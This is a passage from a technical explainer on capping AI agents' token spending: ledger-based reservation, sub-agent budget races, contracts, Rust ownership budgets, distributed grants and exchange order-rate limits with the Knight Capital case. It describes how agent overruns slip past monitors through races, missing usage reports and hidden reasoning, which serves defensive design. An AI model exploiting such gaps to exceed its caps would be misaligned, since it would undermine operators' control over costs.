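A trusted program called the Host loads a fixed plan that divides the task into subtasks. Each subtask receives one token allowance, when the subtasks it depends on are complete. The Host checks completion against the business's own records, such as an order database, and ignores the agent's claim to have finished. The agent can replan freely within a subtask, but neither replanning nor restarting earns it a second allowance. All its model and tool calls pass through a part of the Host called the Gateway, which handles each one in four stages:

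1. Reservation. The Gateway counts the whole request, including instructions, tool descriptions and conversation history, then adds a margin and the reply limit. It moves that many tokens out of the subtask's account and saves a record of the planned call.
2. Dispatch. The Gateway records that it is about to send the request, and sends it. If it never learns the outcome, the reservation stays in place and the Gateway doesn't blindly send the request again.
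3. Settlement. When a verifiable usage record arrives, the Gateway charges the actual tokens and returns the rest of the reservation to the account. A failed call still costs whatever it used.
4. Release. The Gateway checks the result and any relevant side effects before it passes the result to the agent. It can withhold a result that the ledger has already paid for.

Tool calls that use no model tokens go through the same stages, with separate limits. In the experiments, a run could make at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls and last at most 2,100 seconds. Without limits like these, an agent could run tools indefinitely without using any more tokens.

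### The ledger and the bound

BA-Agent keeps every token of the cap in one of five places. If H is the cap for the whole run, the ledger equation is

H = S + P + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery

where S is the settled use, P is the total reserved for calls whose cost is still open, A_node is the unspent balance in subtask accounts, A_ordinary is the balance not yet allocated to any subtask, and A_recovery is a reserve for interrupted subtasks.

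Take a cap of 100,000 and a call with a quote of 10,000 that turns out to use 7,000:

| Moment | S | P | A_node | A_ordinary | A_recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 60,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After reservation | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After settlement | 67,000 | 0 | 13,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000. At the start of the run, S, P and A_node are zero and the other two balances add up to H. After that, tokens only move between the five balances, so the sum never changes and total use stays under the cap.

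None of the balances can become negative either. The Gateway reserves a quote q only if the account holds at least q. At settlement, P falls by q, S rises by the actual use c, and the account gets back q − c, which is non-negative as long as no call exceeds its quote. S and P are two of five non-negative numbers that add up to H, so S + P ≤ H. This sum is the running total R from the general proof for blocking counters, so actual use stays at or below H under the same premises.

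If a usage record shows c > q, the refund q − c is negative and the argument fails. BA-Agent then records a violation, stops sending calls and ends the run. Chen and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't apply to such a run. Even so, the run can exceed H by at most c − q, plus any excess on other calls in progress, because S + P was at most H before the faulty settlement. For example, if 90,000 tokens are settled and a call quoted at 10,000 uses 10,500, the run ends at 100,500.

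OpenAI's controller handles an excess the same way, recording the actual usage and blocking further requests. It also stops and keeps the reservation if the response contains no usage figures, because treating missing figures as zero would let the agent use the same budget twice. Khan cites four reports of missing usage data filed against one agent library.

### How much each subtask needs

The bound on total use holds however the Host divides the tokens, but whether the agent can finish its work depends on the division. Because tokens are reserved, a subtask also needs a larger allowance than it will spend.

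Suppose a subtask makes three calls, each quoted at 10,000 tokens but using only 7,000. The subtask uses 21,000 tokens in total, but it needs an allowance of 24,000, because before the third call it has used 14,000 and must still reserve 10,000. In general, if call j has quote qⱼ and actual use cⱼ, the required allowance is the largest value of c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ over all calls j.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from complete runs on ordinary tasks. They take the value for the most demanding subtask in each training task, find the 95th percentile of those values, and adjust it up or down according to how far similar estimates missed on tasks not used for fitting. The Host takes the larger of this result and the quote for the subtask's first call, then adds 2%.

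Chen and colleagues say that the adjustment is empirical and doesn't guarantee that a given share of new tasks will fit. An estimate that is too low interrupts useful work, but it cannot cause an overshoot.

### Results on ordinary tasks

Chen and colleagues tested BA-Agent on τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), a benchmark in which agents use tools to complete tasks, many of them customer-service requests from simulated users. Its five domains are airline, retail, telecom, banking knowledge and mock, which is very small. Of the 569 tasks, they used 354 to estimate allowances, 88 to choose settings and 127 for the final test. They ran the tests with two language models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

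The comparison agent had the same division into subtasks, tools and simulated users as BA-Agent, but no verified completion, allowances, Gateway or recovery. The division into subtasks therefore can't explain any difference between the two agents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the token limits, because BA-Agent also replaces the conversation from each finished subtask with a short set of facts, which saves tokens even when no limit is close.

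The enforcement made little difference overall on ordinary tasks. With Qwen, both agents completed 76% of tasks, and the comparison agent used an average of 179,400 tokens per task, while BA-Agent used 179,800. With DeepSeek, BA-Agent completed 86% of tasks, compared with 83% for the other agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens.

Results in some domains differed from the averages. BA-Agent used 9.1% more tokens than the comparison agent on telecom tasks with Qwen, and 20.0% fewer on banking tasks. Its success rate with Qwen rose from 90% to 100% in the airline domain and fell from 69% to 64% in retail. These differences are small in absolute terms, and the airline gain amounts to two of 20 test tasks. In the mock domain BA-Agent used 44.3% fewer tokens, but on only three test tasks.

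### Results under induced waste

The researchers then interfered with the tasks in three ways, each at four levels of intensity. In persistent context growth, irrelevant text enters the conversation and stays there, so it uses tokens again in every later call. Oversized tool results add a lot of useless text to a single response. In repeated errors, tools report failures that encourage the agent to keep trying. The table gives the results for Qwen at the highest intensity, with token use averaged per task.

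| Kind of waste | Tokens, comparison agent | Tokens, BA-Agent | Success, comparison agent and BA-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context growth | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | About 211,000 | BA-Agent 3 points lower |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

BA-Agent saved the most tokens when tool results were oversized. As the added text grew from the smallest size to the largest, the comparison agent's use rose from 285,500 tokens to 912,800, while BA-Agent's stayed between 201,400 and 219,300. BA-Agent's success rate was never more than six points lower. It saved less on repeated errors because they caused little extra token use.

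BA-Agent compared least favourably under persistent context growth. At the three lower intensities, it succeeded about as often as the comparison agent or slightly more often. At the highest intensity, it used 22.5% fewer tokens but completed only 43% of tasks, while the comparison agent completed 57%. Average token use divided by success rate was therefore slightly higher for BA-Agent, at about 495,000 tokens per completed task compared with about 482,000.

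With DeepSeek, the savings were similar, about 74% for the largest tool results, but at the highest intensity BA-Agent completed fewer tasks than the comparison agent under all three kinds of waste. With Qwen, it had completed more tasks than the comparison agent under one of them, repeated errors.

These figures are all averages, which can fall even if some runs exceed their cap. The claim that no run exceeds H depends on the ledger argument and its premises, which the experiment wasn't designed to test.

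### The recovery pool

At the start of each run, BA-Agent sets aside 10% of the cap as a recovery pool. With a cap of 100,000 tokens, this leaves 90,000 for ordinary work. An interrupted subtask can draw on the pool if it has used up its allowance, if the Gateway has detected a loop without progress, or if a tool has failed temporarily. Each run allows at most three recovery attempts in total, and the pool is never refilled. If interruptions added tokens, anyone who could cause them could make the agent use tokens without limit.

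Before a recovery attempt, the Host builds a new conversation from verified facts and leaves out any results the Gateway has withheld. The attempt then goes through the same four stages as ordinary work. Because A_recovery is one of the five terms in the ledger equation, recovery can't raise the total above H.

Chen and colleagues also ran BA-Agent without recovery, using Qwen and averaging over all four intensities. The success rate was 21% without recovery and 58% with it under persistent context growth, 23% and 64% for oversized tool results, and 31% and 55% for repeated errors. The token limits still kept token use down without recovery, but most tasks failed.

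The runs used between 19% and 39% of the pool, depending on the kind of waste. The gain could come from the extra tokens, the new conversation, or both. A test with larger initial allowances and no pool would help separate the two causes.

### Effects that accounting cannot undo

Suppose the mailing assistant sends the mail server a request to send an announcement. The server sends it, but the monitor's database fails before the monitor can record the result. The monitor's accounts are now incomplete, and the announcement has already gone out. *Agent libOS* states explicitly that an accounting failure after an external effect cannot undo the effect.

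The system is designed so that a failure at least leaves a record. Before contacting an outside service, such as a mail server, it saves the intended action and reserves the permissions and resources in a single database transaction, which either completes or has no effect. It then rechecks the permissions, contacts the service, records the outcome, and finally settles the resource use. The mail server isn't part of the transaction, so after a crash the database may not match what the server did.

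When the system restarts, it checks for a saved intention for the action. If there is none, it never contacted the service for that action. If there is one and the system can confirm that it didn't send the request, it releases the reservation. If it may have sent the request, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action automatically.

The developer tested this by crashing worker processes at different points in the procedure and restarting them. In all six cases, the outside service received the action at most once. The tests don't show that every action happens exactly once, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. It also notes that restoring an agent from a saved checkpoint doesn't undo anything the agent has done outside the system.

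BA-Agent's release stage has the same limitation. It can keep the mail server's reply out of the assistant's next call, but the organisers' subscribers already have the email. An unknown outcome therefore has to be resolved outside the ledger. Chen and colleagues forbid a retry until the Host has checked the actual state of the business records, which for the mailing assistant would mean looking at the server's list of sent mail.

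## A budget shared among several agents

The mailing assistant could hand parts of its work to sub-agents, one to collect details of the talks and another to draft the announcements. Both would make model calls, possibly at the same time, and the owner would still want one cap on the total.

### A catalogue of overruns

Khan collected public reports of agents that spent more than their owners intended, and counted 63 confirmed overruns in 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. In one, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days. The most expensive case for a single user came to about $2,150.

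Khan looked on GitHub for agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars and either offered a budget setting or had already drawn a complaint there about runaway costs. Khan then searched the projects' issue trackers for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit", and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Besides the 63 overruns, the 110 include 28 cases in which a maintainer acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 requests for such a control, and five borderline cases.

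Khan labelled each report as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. A second rater labelled the reports without seeing Khan's labels. The two agreed on 89% of the reports, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This doesn't directly confirm the count of 63, because that count comes from a separate grouping. Under these labels, 82 of the 110 reports are bugs.

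Khan also sorted the reports into eight mechanisms. The most common were retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step (27 reports), and missing or wrong cost information (22). Another 13 involved conversations that kept growing. In 12 reports the framework had no working budget control, and in 11 the problem was how agents shared work and budget with sub-agents. A second rating of the mechanisms agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.44), partly because one incident can involve several mechanisms. Khan reports this second rating in one passage but says in another that nobody had rated the mechanisms independently, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

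The catalogue shows that overruns recur in projects with different developers. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for their budget problems and has no count of the runs that stayed within budget. Reports rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the use of agents also grew. As a check on the selection, Khan read 186 issues from 20 projects chosen by popularity alone and found similar problems in 12 of the projects. Only one person coded those issues, many of them from the title and first comment.

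### The conservation rule

An agent that delegates work can give each sub-agent a grant, which is a budget of its own. The conservation rule is that the grants may not add up to more than the parent's budget. If the parent also spends on its own calls, that spending counts too. For a parent with budget B, own spending c and grants b₁ to bₖ, the rule is

c + b₁ + … + bₖ ≤ B

If every sub-agent stays within its grant, including whatever it delegates, total spending is at most the left-hand side and therefore at most B. The same argument applies at each level, so an entire tree of agents stays within the top-level budget. For example, if the mailing assistant has 100,000 tokens, it could keep 20,000 and grant 50,000 and 30,000 to two sub-agents. The sub-agent with 50,000 could pass on at most that amount.

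When the delegation plan exists in advance, a program can check the rule before the first model call. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026) do this for coding agents in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*. Each budget limits iterations, calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. In their example, the parent has 30 iterations, 100 calls and 500,000 tokens, and the grants to three sub-agents total 30 iterations, 100 calls and 160,000 tokens. The plan passes, although it leaves the parent no iterations or calls of its own.

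This static check covers only the arithmetic of the plan, so a runtime counter still has to keep each agent within its grant. The proof by Talluri and colleagues also assumes that every tool call has a fixed, known cost. If costs vary randomly, as they do when a model's replies vary in length, Talluri and colleagues guarantee only that expected use stays within the budget.

Software that divides a budget has to reject negative grants. An early version of *Concordat* (2026), a library for conversations between agents, accepted them, so a parent with 10,000 tokens that granted −5,000 to a sub-agent would have ended up with 15,000. The next version fixed this.

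*Agent libOS* counts each use of a resource against the agent that caused it and every agent above it. A parent's counter then includes everything its sub-agents use, so its limit can cap the total even if the sub-agents' separate limits add up to more.

### How two sub-agents spend the same tokens

Suppose the assistant has 10,000 tokens left and lets sub-agents A and B draw on the same balance. Each is about to make a call that will use 7,000 tokens. The software checks the balance before a call and subtracts the tokens afterward.

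| Step | Event | Recorded balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the balance and finds that 7,000 fits | 10,000 |
| 2 | A sends its call and waits for the reply | 10,000 |
| 3 | B reads the balance and finds that 7,000 fits | 10,000 |
| 4 | B sends its call and waits for the reply | 10,000 |
| 5 | A's reply arrives, and the software subtracts 7,000 | 3,000 |
| 6 | B's reply arrives, and the software subtracts 7,000 | −4,000 |

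Each check was correct for the recorded balance, but that balance didn't include the call already in progress. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which event happens first. A race can occur even on a single processor. Python's asyncio, a common way to run several agents at once, switches to another task whenever one has to wait, and a model can take seconds to reply.

The record can also fail to show the overspending. If two sub-agents each read a balance of 10,000 tokens, subtract 7,000 and write back the result, both write 3,000. The record then shows 7,000 tokens used instead of 14,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem for copies of a balance on separate machines.

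Reserving the tokens before each call prevents the race if a lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check and change the balance. Once A reserves 7,000 tokens, B finds 3,000 left, and the software refuses B's call. Dividing the balance in advance also prevents the race, because A and B then have separate balances, but with 5,000 tokens each, neither could make its call.

### Agent Contracts

In late 2025, two agents in a four-agent research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Ye and Tan (2026) recount the case in *Agent Contracts*, which proposes a formal contract for each agent. The contract has seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

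- I: the inputs the agent accepts
- O: the output it must deliver, with a minimum quality
- S: the tools and skills it may use
- R: its limits on resources such as tokens, calls, iterations and dollars
- T: its starting time and maximum duration
- Φ: the conditions for success, each with a weight
- Ψ: the events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded

An agent can write contracts for sub-agents, subject to the conservation rule. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% of the total budget in reserve and returning a finished sub-agent's unused budget to a common pool.

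They combine soft and hard enforcement. Soft enforcement shows the model how much of its budget remains and relies on it to limit its consumption, which it may fail to do. Hard enforcement uses a monitor outside the agent that adds up consumption after each action and halts the agent once it has passed a limit. As with any check made after a call, a single large call can still exceed the budget.

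Ye and Tan tested the contracts in four experiments. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. The contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, while without it they had no token limit and at most six rounds. Average use fell by 90% under contract, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the variance was 525 times lower. The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

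The token cap can't have caused the saving. The 70 runs used a mean of 3,461 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 3,200, so no run can have used much more than 30,000, and none reached the cap of 50,000. The saving must have come from the other differences between the two conditions, such as the limit of three rounds, the limit on model calls, and the messages about the remaining budget.

The second experiment tested delegation. A researcher, an analyst and a reporter worked in turn on 50 topics with a joint budget of 100,000 tokens. Ye and Tan report that the grants never added up to more than the joint budget, so the conservation rule held in every run. But in one run an agent used 56,000 tokens against a grant of 40,000, an overrun of 40%, before the monitor stopped it. The variance in report quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts than without, but only 1.4 times lower if one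 failed run without a contract is excluded.

The other two experiments tested single agents. On 50 logic puzzles, an agent with no extended reasoning and a 30-second time limit got 70% of the answers right. Moderate reasoning and a 90-second limit raised this to 86% and used 75% more tokens. In 24 crisis communication exercises, agents with contracts used 23% fewer tokens than those without, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its own drafts and never submitted anything.

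### A budget that the compiler refuses to copy

A lock works only if the programmer remembers to use it everywhere. Khan's remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler catches some of these mistakes before the program runs. Each value in Rust has a single owner. When a program passes such a value to a function, ownership moves with it, and any later use of the old name is a compile error.

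In Khan's library, a budget is a value of this kind, with no operation for copying it. Spending uses up the budget and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting uses up the budget and returns two smaller ones, and merging turns two budgets into one. If the assistant splits 10,000 tokens into 6,000 for A and 4,000 for B, the program can no longer use the original 10,000. Khan translated the race into Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all of them: giving one budget to two sub-agents, copying it, and using the parent's budget after a split.

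Type theorists call such values affine, meaning a program may use each one at most once. Linear types are stricter and require exactly one use. Khan chose affine types because a sub-agent that stops early can then drop its budget. The tokens are lost, but this cannot cause an overrun.

This statically verifies only the bookkeeping. The compiler verifies that no path through the checked source code spends the same budget value twice, whatever calls the agents make, but it doesn't check how the agents choose those calls. The cap itself is still enforced at runtime, by arithmetic on the quote for each call.

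The guarantee has other limits. Code that can create a new budget can give itself more money, so Khan restricts creation to files on a short list that the operator has to review. Other libraries in the same program could forge a budget with what Rust calls unsafe code, which bypasses the compiler's checks, and Khan hasn't audited them for this.

None of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust as its main language, and Khan estimates that Python frameworks account for seven or eight of every ten incidents. Python has no ownership rules, so Khan's Python version marks a budget as used while the program runs, and a mistake shows up only when the faulty code runs.

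### The race experiment

Khan tested the remedy by starting three sub-agents at once, each with one call to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The table gives amounts in thousandths of a cent. The quote for each call was 31, and the actual cost was 23 in every row but the last.

| Program | Cap | Runs over the cap | Calls allowed per run | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared budget, no lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
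| Python, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents checked the same balance before any of them had recorded its spending. Each disciplined alternative kept to the cap in all 30 runs. Khan set the model to give nearly the same answer every time, so the 30 runs nearly repeat one run. They show how overspending can happen but don't measure how often it happens in practice. Khan found that the program without a lock exceeded the cap only when the three calls together cost more than the cap.

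That finding weakens two of the four successes. Three calls at 23 each would have stayed within the cap of 100 even without protection. The last program used a much shorter prompt, and three calls at 1 each could not have reached the cap of 60. Its lock still worked, because it allowed only the one call whose quote fitted. The split budget stayed within its cap of 60 by allowing no calls, since each share was 20 and each quote was 31. Only the locked Python program both made calls and avoided an overrun that would otherwise have happened.

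The table also shows that locking and splitting can block calls that would fit the budget. Two calls at 23 would have fitted under the cap of 60, but the locked programs allowed only one and the split budget allowed none. Splitting can leave every sub-agent with too little for a single call even when the total would cover several.

With only one agent there is no race, and Khan found that a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did as well as the Rust library. Neither exceeded its cap in 30 runs. In a separate comparison with a two-cent cap, the Rust library, a locked Python counter and Agent Contracts all stayed within it. The ownership rules add protection against a programmer's mistake when several agents share a budget. They don't lower the cost of any call or make the cap more accurate.

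The evidence for the remedy comes from a preprint by a single author, Khan, who also wrote the library. The tests mostly involve retry loops, and Khan reports no long-term use by an outside organisation.

### Grants that travel between machines

Rust's ownership rules apply within one running program. If the sub-agents run on different machines, grants and replies travel as messages, which can arrive late or get lost. Zhu and Wang show how spending can then exceed the budget even if the grants never do:

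1. A user allows two payments, and a coordinating agent grants one each to A and B.
2. B makes its payment.
3. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
4. The coordinator stops waiting, assumes that A has failed, and gives A's unused grant to B.
5. B makes another payment.
6. A's original payment goes through.

The user allowed two payments but has made three. Waiting longer wouldn't solve the problem, because the coordinator receives no response whether the payment failed or is just slow.

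Zhu and Wang therefore keep A's grant charged until the payment service proves what happened. If the request never took effect, the coordinator may reuse the grant only after the service also guarantees to reject that request from then on. As in BA-Agent's ledger, the amounts in all states always add up to the original budget. Here a unit can be available, in transit between agents, reserved, awaiting an outcome, spent, or written off. The proof that actual spending also stays within the budget assumes, among other things, complete mediation and a payment service that never charges more than the reserved maximum.

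The method can lock up part of a budget permanently if no proof ever arrives. Zhu and Wang also prove that some of the budget must be divided among machines in advance. If two machines lose contact, no protocol can let either of them spend the same unassigned unit immediately and still guarantee that they won't both spend it. An idle machine's share may therefore go unused.

### What reservation costs

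A program that sets aside enough money to be sure of covering each call usually reserves too much. Khan's default method estimates tokens from the request's length in bytes and adds a safety margin. Across 5,190 calls, it reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5. A method that adjusts to earlier calls had a median of 2.1. Exact token counts reduced the ratio to between 1.0 and 1.1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

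For a company that pays in advance, the excess is money it can't use elsewhere. In Khan's example, a company runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of $0.50. It spends $500 a day but has to set aside $3,000.

In a test with Rig, a Rust framework for building agents, large quotes led to refusals. Khan gave one agent 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05. The library allowed 22 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total, and refused the other 18. At the average cost of about $0.0018 per task, the remaining $0.0096 could have paid for about five more. But the library reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, or roughly $0.0104 per task, which was more than the amount left.

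When four sub-agents shared the same cap, they spent a total of $0.0400 and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. The cap held, but the sub-agents did not get equal shares because the library allowed calls in order of arrival. An owner who needs every sub-agent to finish a minimum amount of work has to reserve part of the budget for each one.

### Charges outside the bound

Khan's proof of the cap excludes models that use hidden reasoning, because the limit on the reply doesn't cover that reasoning, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. Khan's examples include OpenAI's o-series, Anthropic's extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1.

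If the provider offers a separate limit on reasoning tokens, the program can add the cost of that many tokens to the quote. For instance, a limit of 1,024 tokens at $15 per million adds about $0.015 to the quote for each call. The quotes then overestimate the actual cost by even more, and Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost in work with extended thinking. For such models, Khan recommends the provider's own reasoning limit as the main control and the shared budget as a backup.

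The provider's usage reports can also be too low, for instance when a cancelled reply never produces a final report. Khan simulated providers that understate usage, with 1,000 sessions for each case. With accurate reports, no session exceeded its cap. When reports showed half the real usage, 666 sessions exceeded their caps, and the average excess was 13.9%. When reports showed a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%.

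The program can't detect this from its own records. In another simulation, where reported usage was a fifth of real usage, Khan corrected the balance to match the true bill after every three calls. The number of sessions over the cap fell from 1,000 to 593, and the average excess fell to 22.9%. The library doesn't include this check, so an operator would have to add it.

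## Order-rate limits in automated trading

US and EU law require securities firms to check orders against limits before the orders reach a market, whereas the owner of a software agent can usually decide whether to limit its actions. A trading program, or strategy, decides what to buy and sell and sends the orders itself. It may follow rules written by a programmer or a policy learned from data. The same limits apply to both kinds of strategy, because they restrict the price, size, number and total value of the orders.

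### Three ways to limit a rate

A token bucket holds up to b permits and gains r permits per second until it is full. Each action uses one permit, and the monitor blocks an action if less than one whole permit is left. In any interval of t seconds, the agent can take at most b + rt actions, because the bucket starts with at most b permits and gains at most rt more. With b = 10 and r = 1, the agent can take at most 70 actions in 60 seconds.

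A fixed-window counter might allow 100 orders a minute and reset to zero at the start of each minute. An agent can then send 100 orders in the last second of one minute and 100 more in the first second of the next, for a total of 200 orders in two seconds without exceeding the limit in either minute.

A sliding window prevents this because it always covers the 60 seconds before each new request. The mailing assistant's limit of five emails an hour also uses a sliding window.

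| Limiter | Most actions in any 2 seconds | Most actions in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Token bucket, b = 10 and r = 1 | 12 | 70 |
| Fixed window, 100 a minute | 200 | 200 |
| Sliding window, 100 a minute | 100 | 100 |

The sliding window needs the times of the last 100 actions, whereas the bucket needs only the number of permits left and the time of the last update. A bucket guarantees at most 100 actions in any minute only if b + 60r is at most 100. Setting b = 40 and r = 1 meets this condition, but the agent can then sustain only 60 actions a minute. A monitor can enforce all three limits by blocking actions, since only an action can break them.

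Exchanges also throttle orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), published in the rulebook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires a trading venue to publish its throttling policies but allows it to keep its limit on orders per second secret. A firm therefore can't rely on knowing the order rate at which the venue's throttle will take effect.

### What US law requires

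The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) states that the rule is meant to limit the financial exposure that can arise when brokers send orders directly to an exchange. The rule covers orders that a broker sends for customers or with its own money.

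The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) contains the full text. A broker's controls must be "reasonably designed" to reject two groups of orders:

- Orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold, which the broker sets in advance for each customer and for itself as a whole.
- Erroneous orders, meaning those that exceed price or size limits, individually or over a short period, or that look like duplicates.

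The rule lets the broker choose the thresholds and sets no maximum number of orders per second or dollar amount. The broker reviews the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply.

The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't set its own credit threshold. A broker may hand over certain other controls, such as checks on legal requirements, to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to run them. Brokers may also use independent risk-management tools, according to SEC staff guidance reported by the National Law Review.

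### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific about the checks themselves:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range.
- Maximum order values and volumes keep unusually large orders off the market.
- Message limits cap the number of messages that submit, change or cancel orders.
- Execution throttles count how many times a strategy has been applied. After a set number, the trading system shuts down until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
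- A kill function lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded.

The firm sets the values of its own pre-trade limits, as in the US. It must count each order against those limits as soon as it sends the order, as with reserved tokens, without waiting to see whether the order trades. Monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

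If a client trades through a firm's connection, the client's orders must always pass through the firm's controls, and only the firm may change the settings of those controls. The regulation also requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control so that traders cannot conceal unauthorised trades.

The regulation also requires firms to test an algorithm before deployment to ensure that it "does not behave in an unintended manner". These tests cover only the situations that the firm tries, so they give weaker assurance than a static proof would. The runtime limits apply even to an algorithm that has passed the tests.

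### Changes up to 2026

The US rule was still in place in 2026. The eCFR's *Title 17* (2026), part of the continuously updated online edition of the federal code, listed it under its original number and title on 8 July, though a list of titles doesn't show whether the rule's wording has changed. An exemption in the rule cites Rule 611, a separate regulation on the prices at which trades may take place, and that reference may soon need to change. Mondaq's *The SEC Takes Aim At The Trade-Through Rule* (2026) describes an SEC proposal of June 2026 to abolish Rule 611.

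The UK keeps its own version of the EU regulation. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) gives 23 October 2025 as the last update of the chapter containing these controls. *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* (Manta and Marinai, 2026) reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority issued guidance for supervisors and firms on 26 February 2026, covering pre-trade controls and the use of AI. The guidance supplements existing obligations and isn't legally binding, according to the legal information service Lexis+. Neither the UK update nor the guidance establishes whether the EU has amended any of the articles described above, so a firm that depends on their exact wording should check the current consolidated text.

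### How Knight Capital's router failed

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, SMARS, led to a loss of more than $460 million. The SEC described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

SMARS received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to trading venues. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, for instance, it might send ten child orders of 100 shares each. The fault developed in four stages:

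1. Until 2003, Knight used a SMARS function called Power Peg. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight then stopped using the function but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the SMARS code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would no longer stop when a parent order was full.
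3. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server. It started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously, however many shares had already traded.

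Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into millions of child orders. These produced 4 million completed trades for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Those servers then began running Power Peg as well.

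A monitor between the servers and the market could have blocked the excess orders, whichever code produced them. Verifying the strategies behind the customer orders would not have prevented the loss, because those orders were ordinary. Proving the new router code correct would not have helped either, because the eighth server was running the old code.

### Why the existing controls did not stop the orders

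Knight had several controls against erroneous orders, but these checked orders before SMARS received them. The problem was in the child orders that SMARS sent out, and no control compared those with the 212 parent orders.

One control prevented child orders from being priced more than 9.5% above the best available offer, or more than 9.5% below the best available bid, at the time SMARS received the parent order. It did not apply to orders, including the 212, that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Even where it applied, it could not stop repeated orders at ordinary prices.

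Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the 33 Account, which collected the unexplained trades. No software connected this limit to the SMARS router, so the router kept sending orders after the account had exceeded the limit. Position limits for some of Knight's trading groups also did not count orders that had been sent but not yet executed.

Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, displayed positions after the trades took place. It sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the person watching had to know them. On busy days it also ran late and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff saw positions growing in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they could not quickly identify the source because the account held trades from several sources.

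From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

The market access rule was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded after a review that the firm met it. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

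### Which limit would have bounded the loss

The figures in the SEC's order allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of limit would have saved. Knight had four million executions in 45 minutes, or about 1,480 per second. It lost $460 million, or about $115 per execution and $170,000 per second. The loss was about 6.9% of Knight's final position of $6.65 billion, counting both shares held and shares sold short.

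A limit on the size of each order would probably have had no effect, because the executions averaged only about 99 shares. The table shows five other limits, on the assumption that each child order leads to one execution and that the loss per execution, or per dollar of position, would have been the same as it was that day.

| Limit | Setting | What it would have allowed | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
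| Rate of child orders from all servers together | 100 a second | About 270,000 orders in 45 minutes | $31 million |
| Number of child orders per parent order | 100 | At most 21,200 orders | $2.4 million |
| Position across the whole firm | $100 million | $100 million | $6.9 million |
| Position in the 33 Account | $2 million | $2 million | $140,000 |
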